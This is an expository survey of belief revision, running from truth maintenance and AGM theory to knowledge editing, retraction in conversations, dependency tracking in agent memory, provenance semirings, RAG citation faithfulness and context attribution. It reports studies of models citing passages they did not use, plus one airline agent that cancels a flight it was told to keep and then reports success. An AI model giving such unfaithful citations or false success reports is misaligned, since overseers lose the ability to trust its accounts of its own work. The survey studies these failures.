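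Harman's position is easier to defend when people have merely forgotten their evidence. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that someone whose evidence gets worse over time should keep the beliefs that the earlier, better evidence supported, since dropping them would foreseeably make the person's beliefs less accurate. Feldman takes a middle position. He couldn't recall how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had corrected this one, which gave him a new justification to replace the lost one. Feldman considers a belief that next Sunday will be sunny unjustified if the person has no forecast in mind and no such track record. So it can be reasonable to keep a belief after losing the record of where it came from, but if someone discredits its source,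 the belief needs other support.

### Coherence theories and Doyle's reply

The best-known formal coherence theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents what someone believes as a set of propositions and does not record where they came from. To give up a proposition, the reasoner removes as little else as possible. This usually leaves a choice, because someone who believes both α and β and has to give up the conjunction "α and β" could drop either. The theory therefore ranks propositions by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up, and the reasoner drops the less entrenched one.

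Gärdenfors (2011), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, a paper first published in 1990, argued that such a ranking can do the work of stored reasons. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. They then give up the belief about rain. Whether the hat belief goes too depends on which of two statements is more entrenched:

- It is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat.
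- It is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat.

If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing the hat, the reasoner ranks the upper statement higher and gives up the belief that he is wearing it. If Oscar wears the hat in all weathers, the reasoner ranks the lower statement higher and keeps the belief. It makes the right retraction without having stored a justification. Gärdenfors also called keeping track of sources "intellectually extremely costly", and thought it rarely worth the trouble because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

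Doyle answered the charges that stored reasons are psychologically unrealistic, unconservative, uneconomic and superfluous. Doyle accepted the psychological findings but denied that they mattered, because people may well prefer a program that reasons differently from them if they do better with it. This argument holds for a program designed to keep reasons, but it does not reassure us about a system that nobody designed to keep them.

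The charge of being unconservative comes from Harman's principle that one may go on believing something unless there is a special reason not to. Doyle pointed out that a truth maintenance system can adopt this principle by giving each belief α an extra justification when it first comes in:

⟨– | someone has directly challenged α → α⟩

This works, but a program that does it fails the retraction test. If Anna takes back her remark and there is no notice, nobody has said that the bridge is open, so the belief that it is closed stays in merely because it was in before. With Doyle's construction, a system of stored reasons can express Harman's policy, but the two policies still give different results in Anna's case.

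Doyle observed that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two approaches need. Without out-lists, the time to update a set of beliefs grows at worst with the cube of their number. With out-lists it can grow exponentially, but so can the time to revise beliefs by a fixed entrenchment ranking. The ranking can't stay fixed, because each new inference changes which beliefs support which. If it contains all the information in the reasons, updating it should take about as much work as updating the reasons. This argument depends on that assumption, and Doyle admitted he had no precise analysis of how much work updating takes. The argument also doesn't address Gärdenfors's other premise, about how often sources fail. If they almost never fail, even a record that takes little work to keep is wasted effort, and how often they fail depends on the setting.

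Doyle's answer to the charge that reasons are superfluous is the strongest of the four. The best available definition of a reason in terms of entrenchment counts α as a reason for β if giving up α always means giving up β too. This works for Oscar's hat when rain is the only reason for it. It fails for the closed bridge, as the dispositional test of basing does, because neither of the two independent supports would count as a reason. Doyle doubted that a better definition of this kind could be found.

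*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, written in response to this exchange, proves that the two kinds of theory are mathematically equivalent, which weakens any claim that only one of them is a coherent account of revision. The proof doesn't settle which kind is easier to maintain. Doyle's practical point still seems right here, because a solver that has just made an inference already has the premises and conclusion, but would have to work out a new ranking. Pollock and Gillies argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no account can succeed with only a set of beliefs and their logical relations, because proper revision has to consult the arguments behind the beliefs.

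### Changing a fact in the parameters

A language model has no stored justifications, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour whether withdrawing a fact also changes the conclusions that depended on it. Even withdrawing a fact from the parameters is difficult. The closest available method is knowledge editing, in which researchers adjust some of the parameters so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. Any other answers that depended on the old fact should then change too. Cohen and colleagues called these changes ripple effects and in 2024 published RippleEdits, a benchmark that *ChainEdit* (2025) credits as the first systematic way to measure them.

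*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the tests with the musician Prince. Suppose an edit gives Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also name the new sibling when a question refers to Prince by another name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records, and it should leave unrelated facts about Prince unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes two further tests. One checks whether facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule change with it. For example, the new person should have Prince as a sibling. The other checks whether the model keeps other correct answers to the same question, such as Prince's other siblings.

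*SUIT* (2025) reports accuracy on all six tests for three editing methods, after 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects:

| What should happen after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences change | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Answers about the new sibling are right | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| The edit holds when the question describes Prince indirectly | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
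| The edit holds under Prince's other names | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other correct answers survive | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated facts survive | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

The two newer methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, carried the new fact over to every alias but changed at most about a quarter of its logical consequences, too few by the standard of the retraction test. They also altered unrelated facts, which should have stayed the same under that test, and scored no higher than 0.6 on them.

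Researchers have used similarity between facts to try to predict where an edit will spread. *ChainEdit* reports that one group found that unwanted changes tend to affect facts the model represents similarly, while another studied wanted changes by comparing the parameter adjustments that two facts call for. Neither kind of similarity measures whether one fact is a reason for the other.

Still, when a consequence doesn't change after an edit, the model may have learned it from a separate text and so still have support for it. RippleEdits grades models by what follows logically from the new fact, because nobody has a record of what each answer in the parameters was based on. An edit also replaces the old fact, whereas a retraction would only remove it.

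### Taking something back in a conversation

When someone withdraws a claim in a conversation with a language model, the claim stays in the context above the correction, and the model processes both every time it answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses Christian and Mazor's earlier distinction between telling a model to ignore information and preventing it from seeing the information. It also cites Lou and Sun's finding that stronger GPT models' estimates still drifted towards a number the models had been told to ignore.

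*Lost with a Map* (2026) measures how long a value keeps influencing a model's answers after it has been replaced. The researchers gave eight models a value, updated it later in the conversation, and intervened on the original mention of each value to see how much the answer depended on it. Right after the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four of them no longer did, and the other four (a Llama model, a Mistral model and two OLMo models) depended more on the old mention. The old mention's effect ranged from 4.73 to 11.59 units of log-probability. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, even the smallest effect changes the probability by a factor of more than 100.

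Some lasting influence is harmless, since a model has to use the old value to explain what changed. Relying more on the old value than on its replacement is harder to justify. The interventions applied only to the original mentions, so later text that repeated either value could have added to its influence or offset it.

An acknowledgement is poor evidence that a model has dropped a claim. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a clarification and then give an answer influenced by the interpretation the clarification ruled out.

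*DeltaLogic* (2026) comes closest to the full retraction test. It takes a logic problem with a known answer and inserts, deletes or replaces one premise, so that whether the answer should change is also known. It counts stale commitments, where the answer should have changed but didn't, separately from unnecessary revisions. Small models (up to about 4 billion parameters) that seemed competent on the original problems still failed after these edits, and models of similar size failed in different ways.

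An experiment can rule out the lingering words as the explanation by never showing them. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) studies models that investigate a case and decide when they have enough evidence to close it. The researchers removed the items that a teacher model had cited as grounds for its conclusion, and compared the result with a control version of the same case that had the same number of items. Before fine-tuning, one model still closed 87% of the cases whose grounds had been removed, only 6 percentage points below its rate on the controls. Gemini closed 93%, only 7 points below its rate on the controls. Fine-tuning widened the first model's gap to 26 points. The remaining evidence may have been enough in some cases, as with the traveller's notice, and the researchers say that their controls limit this possibility without excluding it. Still, the effect of training suggests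 that the original models' decisions had depended little on whether the grounds were there.

Other researchers keep the record of dependencies outside the model. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a language model translates each utterance into one or more of eight standard operations, and an ordinary program stores the resulting dependencies. When a speaker withdraws a premise, the program follows the links to everything that relied on it, in time proportional to the size of the record and without calling the model. The paper proves that these retractions are exact given the record, but if the model misread an utterance, the program will retract the wrong conclusions.

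*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) has the model report which sets of evidence support each item it adds to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The researchers can use this report to predict whether the model will still produce an item after some evidence is deleted, then check the prediction by running the same model on the rest. They argue against asking a second model whether the remaining evidence supports the item, because maintaining the graph requires knowing whether the original model would still have produced it.

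### Verdicts in an agent's memory

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may work for the same user over many sessions. What it learned in earlier sessions is stored in an external memory, from which the software retrieves only a few records for each new request. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) borrows the truth maintenance rule for this setting. When a source changes, the software revisits everything derived from it and everything derived from earlier failed checks that nobody has yet repaired. The software can follow this rule only if it can trace what was derived from what.

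*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALLOUT, a benchmark that tests what happens when an agent keeps a conclusion after its support is withdrawn. The agent publishes items such as software packages and can check each one with a verification tool, at a cost. It remembers past checks so that it doesn't have to repeat them.

In one of the benchmark's histories, the user pastes a document in session 1 showing that the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which relies on the signing key onyx v4. The agent checks all three, they pass, and the memory records this. In session 23 the user mentions that the issuer has revoked onyx v4, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The software retrieves the record that grouse v2 passed, but nothing about onyx v4. Every record in the memory was true when the software wrote it, but with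 an ordinary memory the agent published the library even though it no longer passed.

The distance between the news and the damage is typical of such failures. Whoever revokes a key knows which key it is, but usually not what other people have built on it, so the announcement names only the key. The consequences appear several links away, in objects that the announcement never mentions. Wang and colleagues define the dependence precisely. If *own(v)* means that nothing is wrong with version *v* itself, then

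pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u) for every u that v rests on

The distance *d* of an object is the number of links between it and the nearest failed object it depends on. A revoked key has *d* = 0, and the library two links above it has *d* = 2.

A smarter agent therefore wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two histories differ only in whether someone revoked the key, and the software retrieves the same records about grouse v2 in both. The agent sees the same text each time, so it will make the same decision, and whether it publishes or refuses, it will be wrong in one of the histories. It can be right in both only by running the check that the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

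#### How Tether stores and withdraws verdicts

The solution that Wang and colleagues propose, called Tether, depends on timing. By the time the key fails, the library is long out of view, but when the agent first verified the library, the document listing what it rests on was right there. So Tether writes the dependency down at that point:

1. After each session, a language model updates the memory. Whenever it records a verdict, it also lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on.
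2. Before the next request, an ordinary program looks through the whole store for bad versions. A version is bad if its own verdict is "failed" or "unsettled", or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object.
3. The program follows the links down from every passing verdict. If it reaches a bad version, it shows the agent "unsettled" in place of "passed".
4. The agent, which never sees the links, checks unsettled objects and relies on the memory for the rest.

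The program repeats steps 2 and 3 at every request and does not change the stored verdicts. A verdict therefore returns when its support is restored, much as the ferry plan did in Doyle's system after the all-clear.

The main experiment had 60 simulated worlds, covering software, research and manufacturing, and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna played every role. The model simulating the user had no information about what the study was testing, and an agent without memory recorded the histories so that every memory system started from the same conversations. The researchers compared Tether with an agent that checks everything, with Tether's memory without the links, and with three published memory systems, Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti. All the agents had instructions to reuse what memory already established.

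| Memory | Failing downstream objects that the agent published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Facts without links | 62% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Without the links, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 downstream objects that should have failed, compared with four when it had them. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything. Without links, the error rate rose with distance from the failure, from 55% at one link to 71% at three or more. When the agent relied on an outdated verdict without checking, it published 645 times out of 657 if the retrieved records didn't mention the failed object. It still published 199 times out of 318 if they did, so it often failed to connect the failure with the verdict even when it had both. Giving the agent and the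 memory-writing model the entire store still left the overall downstream error rate at 25%.

Graphiti's result shows that looking for contradictions isn't enough to catch conclusions that have lost their support. Graphiti is designed to retire a fact when a newer one contradicts it, but "someone revoked onyx v4" doesn't contradict "grouse v2 passed", because the two sentences have no object in common. Graphiti and A-Mem were fairly safe mainly because the agent kept checking anyway.

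Tether did less well on the other half of the retraction test. It withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on objects that were still fine, always because a higher version of something they depended on had appeared. These mistakes led to extra checks but not to unsafe publications. The cruder method of withdrawing every verdict whenever anything fails was equally safe downstream but took 32% more checks.

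#### Who should follow the links

It matters that a program, rather than the model, follows the links. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent the records that each verdict rested on and let it reason about them, it published 2.6% of the failing downstream objects, which is far better than 62% but several times Tether's rate. *NAQD Env* (2026) reports a much worse result on a task in which the dependencies are explicit and the model has to decide what to withdraw. Across three models, three prompts and 350 scenarios, the models made at most 6% of the required withdrawals, and only one of the 3,150 runs was correct throughout.

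These experiments also measured the overhead that worried Gärdenfors. Each link in Tether takes up about 80 bytes, and together the links make up 11% of the store. Writing them raised the memory-writing model's token use by 21%, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. This overhead is not extreme, but FALLOUT includes failures by design. Before any failure had occurred, the memory without links was perfectly safe and needed slightly fewer checks than Tether (0.28 per object against 0.36), as Gärdenfors would have predicted for a world in which sources seldom fail.

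Recording what each conclusion depends on can save work even when it doesn't prevent a mistake. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) compared two ways of updating a workflow after a policy change. Both brought the workflow up to date, but over three runs, redoing everything repeated 18 tasks, while following recorded dependencies repeated three. Salas wrote the small test cases for this system, so they show how the mechanism works but not how much work it would save elsewhere.

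#### When nobody records the link

In the main experiment, the user stated an object's dependencies in the same message that asked for its verification. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which the dependencies and the request could arrive in different sessions. Tether's rate of unsafe downstream publication was 0.6% when they arrived together, 9.4% when the dependencies came first, and 22.1% when the dependencies came after the verdict. The memory-writing model had captured all the links in the first case, 84% in the second, and 66% in the third. The agent published one failing object out of 370 when the chain of links was complete, and 40 out of 81 when a link was missing.

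When the dependencies came first, the losses were links whose descriptions the model hadn't retrieved. It recorded none of these 52 links, but all 274 whose descriptions it had retrieved. De Kleer's module had the same weakness, since it could track only what the solver reported. In this version of the benchmark, A-Mem and Graphiti were safer than Tether, with rates of 2% to 3%, but their agents checked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues advise an agent that must avoid even one bad publication to check nearly everything too when its links may be incomplete.

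Tether leaves more errors with weaker models. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the memory and acted on it, Tether cut unsafe downstream publication from 78% to 30%, and every remaining error came from a link or a failure that the model hadn't recorded. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which recorded nearly all the links, the rate fell from 20% to 0.6%.

The researchers also replayed 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go, using the dependencies listed in real libraries. When the simulated user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, the agent without links published 62% of the affected downstream objects, and the agent with Tether published none. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the memory-writing model usually failed to note which versions the advisory covered, and with either memory the agent published about two thirds of the directly affected versions.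 The agent with Tether still published no affected downstream objects, but only because Tether's rule about higher versions had already withdrawn them. Without that rule, it published 54% of them.

FALLOUT leaves out a case that the older systems handled, in which a conclusion loses one support but another is still enough to justify it. An object in FALLOUT passes only if everything it rests on passes, so Tether is correct to withdraw a verdict when anything beneath it fails. But if Anna took back her remark at the river, the same rule would wrongly withdraw the belief that the bridge is closed, although the notice still supports it. To avoid this, a memory has to record which supports are sufficient by themselves, as de Kleer's labels do. *NAQD Env* does include conclusions that keep a sufficient support. Its researchers fine-tuned models to withdraw more of the conclusions that should be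 withdrawn, but those models still mishandled the ones that should be kept.

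## Which sources contributed to an answer and which merely agree with it

A list of sufficient supports shows that the traveller could justify taking the ferry without Anna's word, but not which source the traveller relied on. Suppose the traveller reads the notice, decides on the ferry, and only then meets Anna, who also says that the bridge is closed. Her remark corroborates the decision but didn't contribute to it, because the traveller had already decided.

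Any reliable source that agrees is enough to check whether the bridge is closed, but explaining why the traveller went wrong, or deciding what to recheck after a source turns out to be false, requires knowing which sources contributed. Database researchers have defined these relations exactly, which is easier because anyone can inspect the steps of a database program.

### Where a value came from and why it is in the result

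A database stores tables of rows, and a query computes new rows from them. Buneman, Khanna and Tan, in *Why and Where*, distinguish two kinds of provenance for the result. Where-provenance is the place in the input from which the query copied a value. Why-provenance is the input data that influenced whether the result exists. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, make why-provenance precise with witnesses. A witness is a set of input rows sufficient for the result to appear, and the why-provenance of a result is a list of witnesses.

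Their example is a travel website with a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours offers two, one in Santa Cruz and one in Monterey, so its row in the result has two witnesses, each consisting of the BayTours row in the agency table and one of the boat tours. An earlier notion, called lineage, merges these into a single list of three rows, which hides that either tour would have been enough.

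The name of another agency, HarborCruz, appears in both the agency table and the tour table. If the query takes the name from the agency table, the name's where-provenance is its location in that table. A programmer could rewrite the query to take the name from the tour table instead, which would change the where-provenance but not the results on any possible database. Such a rewrite can also change the list of witnesses, but never the minimal witnesses, which are those that would no longer be sufficient if any row were removed.

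Minimal witnesses therefore depend only on which results a query gives for which inputs, while the origin of a copied value depends on how the query produces those results. Similarly, someone who studies a language model from the outside can vary the documents to find out which ones suffice for an answer, but can't determine where the model took the answer from, because two models with identical behaviour could have taken it from different places.

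### Polynomials that record how sources combine

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) showed that when a database records only the set of rows that contributed to a result, it doesn't record which of those rows the result needs. In their example, two result rows have the same recorded set of input rows, {r, s}, but the query can compute the first from r alone and the second from s alone. If s turns out to be unreliable, only the first result survives.

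Their remedy is to give each input row a variable and to calculate with the variables as the query works through the rows. When the query joins two rows, it multiplies their variables. When it can reach the same result in several ways, it adds them. The two result rows then get different polynomials:

2r² + rs and 2s² + rs

The polynomial 2r² + rs records three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses both r and s. Setting s to 0 reduces this polynomial to 2r² and the other polynomial to 0.

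The calculation follows the rules of school algebra without subtraction. Mathematicians call any system that obeys these rules a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues proved that, in any such system, substituting values into the polynomial afterwards gives the same value as running the query with those values from the start. A program can therefore store the polynomial once and decide later what to calculate from it. For example, with r = 5 and s = 1 in ordinary arithmetic, 2r² + rs equals 55, so the query produces 55 copies of the result from five copies of r and one of s.

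For the ferry, let a stand for Anna's word, c for the notice and d for the timetable. The traveller can learn that the bridge is closed from Anna or from the notice, and also needs the timetable, so the polynomial for "take the ferry" is

(a + c)d = ad + cd

To get a level of trust from this, we need a meaning for addition and multiplication. *Semirings of Evidence* (2023) suggests using confidence scores between 0 and 1, with the maximum in place of addition. Under this best-derivation rule, each derivation scores the product of the trust in its sources, and the conclusion gets the highest score. With a = 0.6, c = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the result is

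max(0.6, 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.72

If the painter of the notice copied Anna, we replace c with ac, where c now measures trust in the copying alone:

(a + ac)d gives max(0.6, 0.6 × 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.48

The derivation that relies directly on Anna has always scored 0.48. Trust in the plan falls because the derivation that had scored higher depended on the notice being independent of her.

These scores are not probabilities. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) gives a statement and its negation a confidence of one third each, whereas their probabilities would have to sum to 1. Agreement also doesn't raise the score under the best-derivation rule, since an independent notice yields 0.72 with or without Anna. If each of the three numbers were instead the probability that its source is right, and the sources were independent, the chance that the timetable and at least one of the other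 two sources are right would be (1 − 0.4 × 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.768. Anna's agreement would then raise the result from 0.72 to 0.768.

| What we calculate | Independent notice, (a + c)d | Copied notice, (a + ac)d |
|---|---|---|
| Number of derivations | 2 | 2 |
| Trust by the best derivation | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Probability that some derivation has only correct sources | 0.768 | 0.48 |
| Minimal sets of sources that suffice | {a,d}, {c,d} | {a,d} |

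Counting derivations gives 2 in both columns, so a count of agreeing sources does not reveal that one of them copied another.

### How polynomials relate to environments

The environments in de Kleer's labels are what is left of a polynomial after further simplification. Using a source twice counts the same as using it once, and so does reaching the result twice from the same sources. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) describes the remaining rule, called absorption:

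x + xy = x

De Kleer's system applies the same rule when it deletes an environment that contains another. In the polynomial ad + cd, neither term contains the other, so both remain and match the environments {A,D} and {C,D}. When the notice is a copy, the polynomial is ad + acd. Because acd contains ad, the polynomial reduces to ad, which matches {A,D}.

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) states this correspondence and uses it in a ledger for AI research agents. The ledger stores the sets of evidence that suffice for each claim and withdraws the claim when no complete set is left. In a check on 300 artificial research histories, programs modeled on Doyle's and de Kleer's systems both identified exactly the items each revision affected.

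Before absorption, the polynomial still contains the term acd, which shows that the news also came through the notice. Keeping the polynomial also makes it easier to handle copying that is discovered late. De Kleer's solver had to allow for copying in advance, but a program that has kept the polynomial can substitute ac for c wherever it occurs and recalculate.

Keeping the brackets also saves space. If a plan depends on 20 facts and each fact has two sources, listing the plan's environments takes more than a million entries. The product of 20 brackets, (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₂₀ + b₂₀), contains only 40 variables, and a program can use it to calculate the plan's trust in 39 operations. It needs to multiply out the brackets, which produces the million entries, only if someone wants a list of every sufficient set.

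A polynomial, like a truth maintenance system, is only as accurate as its recorded dependencies. Kumar and colleagues damaged the records in their artificial histories and measured how many of the statements that should have been withdrawn stayed in force. The share was 17.2% when they deleted 5% of the true links, and 23.4% when they added false links at a rate of 10% and kept all the true ones. A false support link makes a source that merely agrees with a claim look like sufficient grounds for it, so the claim stays in force when its real grounds fail. The percentages depend on how the researchers generated the histories, but they show that recording too many sources can be as harmful as recording too few.

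### Judging a language model's citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's context, and the model often cites them in its answer. A reader may take a citation to mean either that the passage supports the sentence or that the model got the sentence from it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls the first property correctness and the second faithfulness. If a model recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the document agrees with the answer but did not contribute to it.

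The polynomials show why deleting documents can't always separate a source that contributed to an answer from one that merely agrees with it. Suppose a model learned in training that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, so it can give the answer without any document. If p stands for a document that states the fact and 1 for the parameters, which are always available, the polynomial for the answer is 1 + p. By absorption that equals 1, so the document disappears from the minimal sets, as the copied notice did. It disappears even if the model read the answer from the document.

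Many evaluations measure only whether the cited text agrees with the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), for example, uses similarity in meaning between the cited text and the claim as a proxy for faithfulness. It also uses judgments by people and a language model of whether the citation supports the claim. A passage could score perfectly on all of these measures even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer.

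In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether a citation can be moved without changing the evidence for the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five retrieved passages, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

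The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Since the model always gave the same output for the same input, none of these citations would have moved without the added words. In a variant of the test, the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for some other sentence. The new answer cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, but these rates don't show a large effect, because the original answers by design cited the passage every time.

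Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had rates close to the original model's, and the third did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so any improvement in how these agents cite is probably smaller than that. This is unsurprising because the reward depended on the answer, regardless of where the agent found it.

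The researchers conclude that adding four words was enough to make the model cite a source it hadn't used. Their test supports a slightly weaker claim, because the added words were in the context during the second run and may have influenced the answer. The test does show that a few matching words can outweigh a passage that answers the question. A citation that doesn't change in this test may still be unfaithful, because the model could recall the answer from training and then choose the best supporting passage by carefully comparing meanings.

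Van Dort and Heuss looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document, and told the model to cite only relevant ones. Then they copied activations from one run to the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, copying only those at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. These activations seem to encode that the name also occurred in the document. If the model cited a document because it had found the answer there, one would expect the activations at the word that gave the answer to matter more than they did.

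Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on the answers. Citing a source is therefore at least partly separate from producing the answer. Matching names is a reasonable shortcut when there is one short document, since a document that mentions Uganda is probably the one that gives its capital. It may work less well when a question needs several documents. On 6,808 questions of that kind, the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time, and 2.4% after the intervention. These figures are probably too low, because the scoring didn't count citations in a different format, such as "from Document 1".

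### Tracing an answer back through a conversation

A faithful citation can still miss the original source if the cited text is a summary of something else. This often happens with agents, which look things up, restate the results and act on them many turns later. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the context a piece of output depends on. Most methods do this in a single pass over the whole conversation.

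*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer in turn 28 that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had worked this out in turn 24 from the customer's health problem, mentioned in turn 23, and an insurance entry in the booking record, which appeared in turn 9. It had found the booking with a user ID from turn 3. Single-pass attribution gave its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance, so nobody could use it to check the claim.

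Tokengeist applies an existing attribution method repeatedly:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the words in question, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. Stop at any turn written by the user or the developer. From a tool's output, go to the model turn that called the tool. From a model turn, return to step 1 and trace that turn in the same way, up to eight links back.
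4. Of the links leading back from each turn, drop those that score less than 85% of the strongest.

This resembles the polynomial substitution where we replaced the notice with what it was copied from. Unlike systems such as Tether, which record dependencies when they arise, Tokengeist has to estimate them afterwards.

The researchers tested the method on 622 conversations between customers and agents, using four open models for the tracing. The simplest scoring method averages the model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given token. A single pass with this method found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and the set of conversations, and recursive tracing found 82% to 94%. With a noisier scoring method based on random sampling, recursive tracing raised the range from 14–55% to 38–92%.

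These percentages measure source recall, which doesn't penalize naming wrong sources as well. The results are more modest on edge F1, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed and false links. With averaged attention, the score rose from 36–40 to 66–73 on the shorter conversations and from 16–21 to 50–55 on the longer ones. Recursive tracing is clearly better by this measure too, but it still gets many links wrong in long conversations.

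It is less clear that the sources it finds influenced the answer. Language models wrote the reference records, with checks by the researchers, and the records list the turns that contain the information needed to account for the answer. GPT-4.1 had written the agent's side of the longer conversations, so the attention weights came from models that hadn't produced the text. Recursion still raised source recall on these conversations from 40% to 77% for a scoring method that only compares the meaning of sentences, without using any model's internal states. High recall can therefore come from following a chain of related statements.

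Two further results are better evidence that the sources contributed. Recall on the longer set rose from 31% to 89% when Llama traced conversations in which it had generated the agent's turns itself. The second result uses ContextCite, which removes parts of the context and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. Recursive tracing with ContextCite reached an edge F1 of 65 to 67 on the shorter conversations, close to the result with attention. The links that Tokengeist finds therefore largely agree with the effects of deletion, at least when no second source supports the same answer.

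A source can also contribute to an answer without supporting it. In one of the conversations, a customer asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. Its report can be traced to the original request, which no longer justified anything. A reviewer needs this link to find the mistake, but a search for supporting evidence would miss the link.

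Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their definitions in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for agents. They define execution provenance as the record of everything that happened in a run and what influenced what. Evidence tracing keeps the links that show support, contradiction or copied content, and omits those that show only cause or procedure. In the 71 works they reviewed, they found few systems that use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as both checking claims and finding faults. They also found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to outcome, and little reporting of records that reveal tampering. They collected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they could have missed systems or benchmarks that those citations don't lead to.

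### Telling memory from a supplied document

When a document and the model's training agree, the model's answer doesn't show which of them it came from. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of the source in the model's activations. They borrowed the idea from reality monitoring, the psychological study of how people tell perceived events from imagined ones.

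They ran each model on a passage twice, once with the passage in its context and once without, and compared the activations at the last token. For each selected layer ℓ they calculated

sₗ = (hₗ with the passage − hₗ without it) · vₗ

where vₗ is the direction along which these differences vary most. That gave 10 to 23 numbers per passage, depending on the model. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the passage had been in the model's training data. They used 250 Wikipedia passages for each of nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

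The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen passage from the other group, so chance is 0.5. The best of the likelihood baselines, which use only how predictable the text is to the model, scored 0.55 to 0.60.

Most of the gap between the two-run comparison and the likelihood baselines comes from using activations at all. The comparison averaged 0.84 and the baselines 0.57, while a classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on the activations for the passage alone averaged 0.76. Running the model with and without the passage therefore adds only 0.08 on average. It helps in most of these models, but the passage-only classifier did better on both Llama models.

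#### Exposure to a document is not use of it

The classifier learned from labels that showed whether a passage was in the model's training data. No label showed whether the model had answered from memory or from its context, so the classifier had no opportunity to learn that difference. Whether a passage was in the training data doesn't determine which source the model used. A model may take its answer from a passage in its context even if it also saw that passage in training. It may also answer from memory about a passage it has never seen, because other training texts contained the same fact.

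Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not certify the source of any individual answer. They write that confirming a source would require experiments that force the model to use either its memory or its context. Such experiments are easy to design with invented facts, which a model can't have learned in training, but harder to design with facts the model knows, which are the cases at issue.

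#### Could the dates of the passages explain the result?

It is also uncertain whether the classifier detects exposure. The passages labelled as training data came from Wikipedia before 20 March 2017, and the others from after 1 February 2018. Later passages can mention later events, people and dates. A classifier could score well by recognising these differences, even if being in the training data left no trace.

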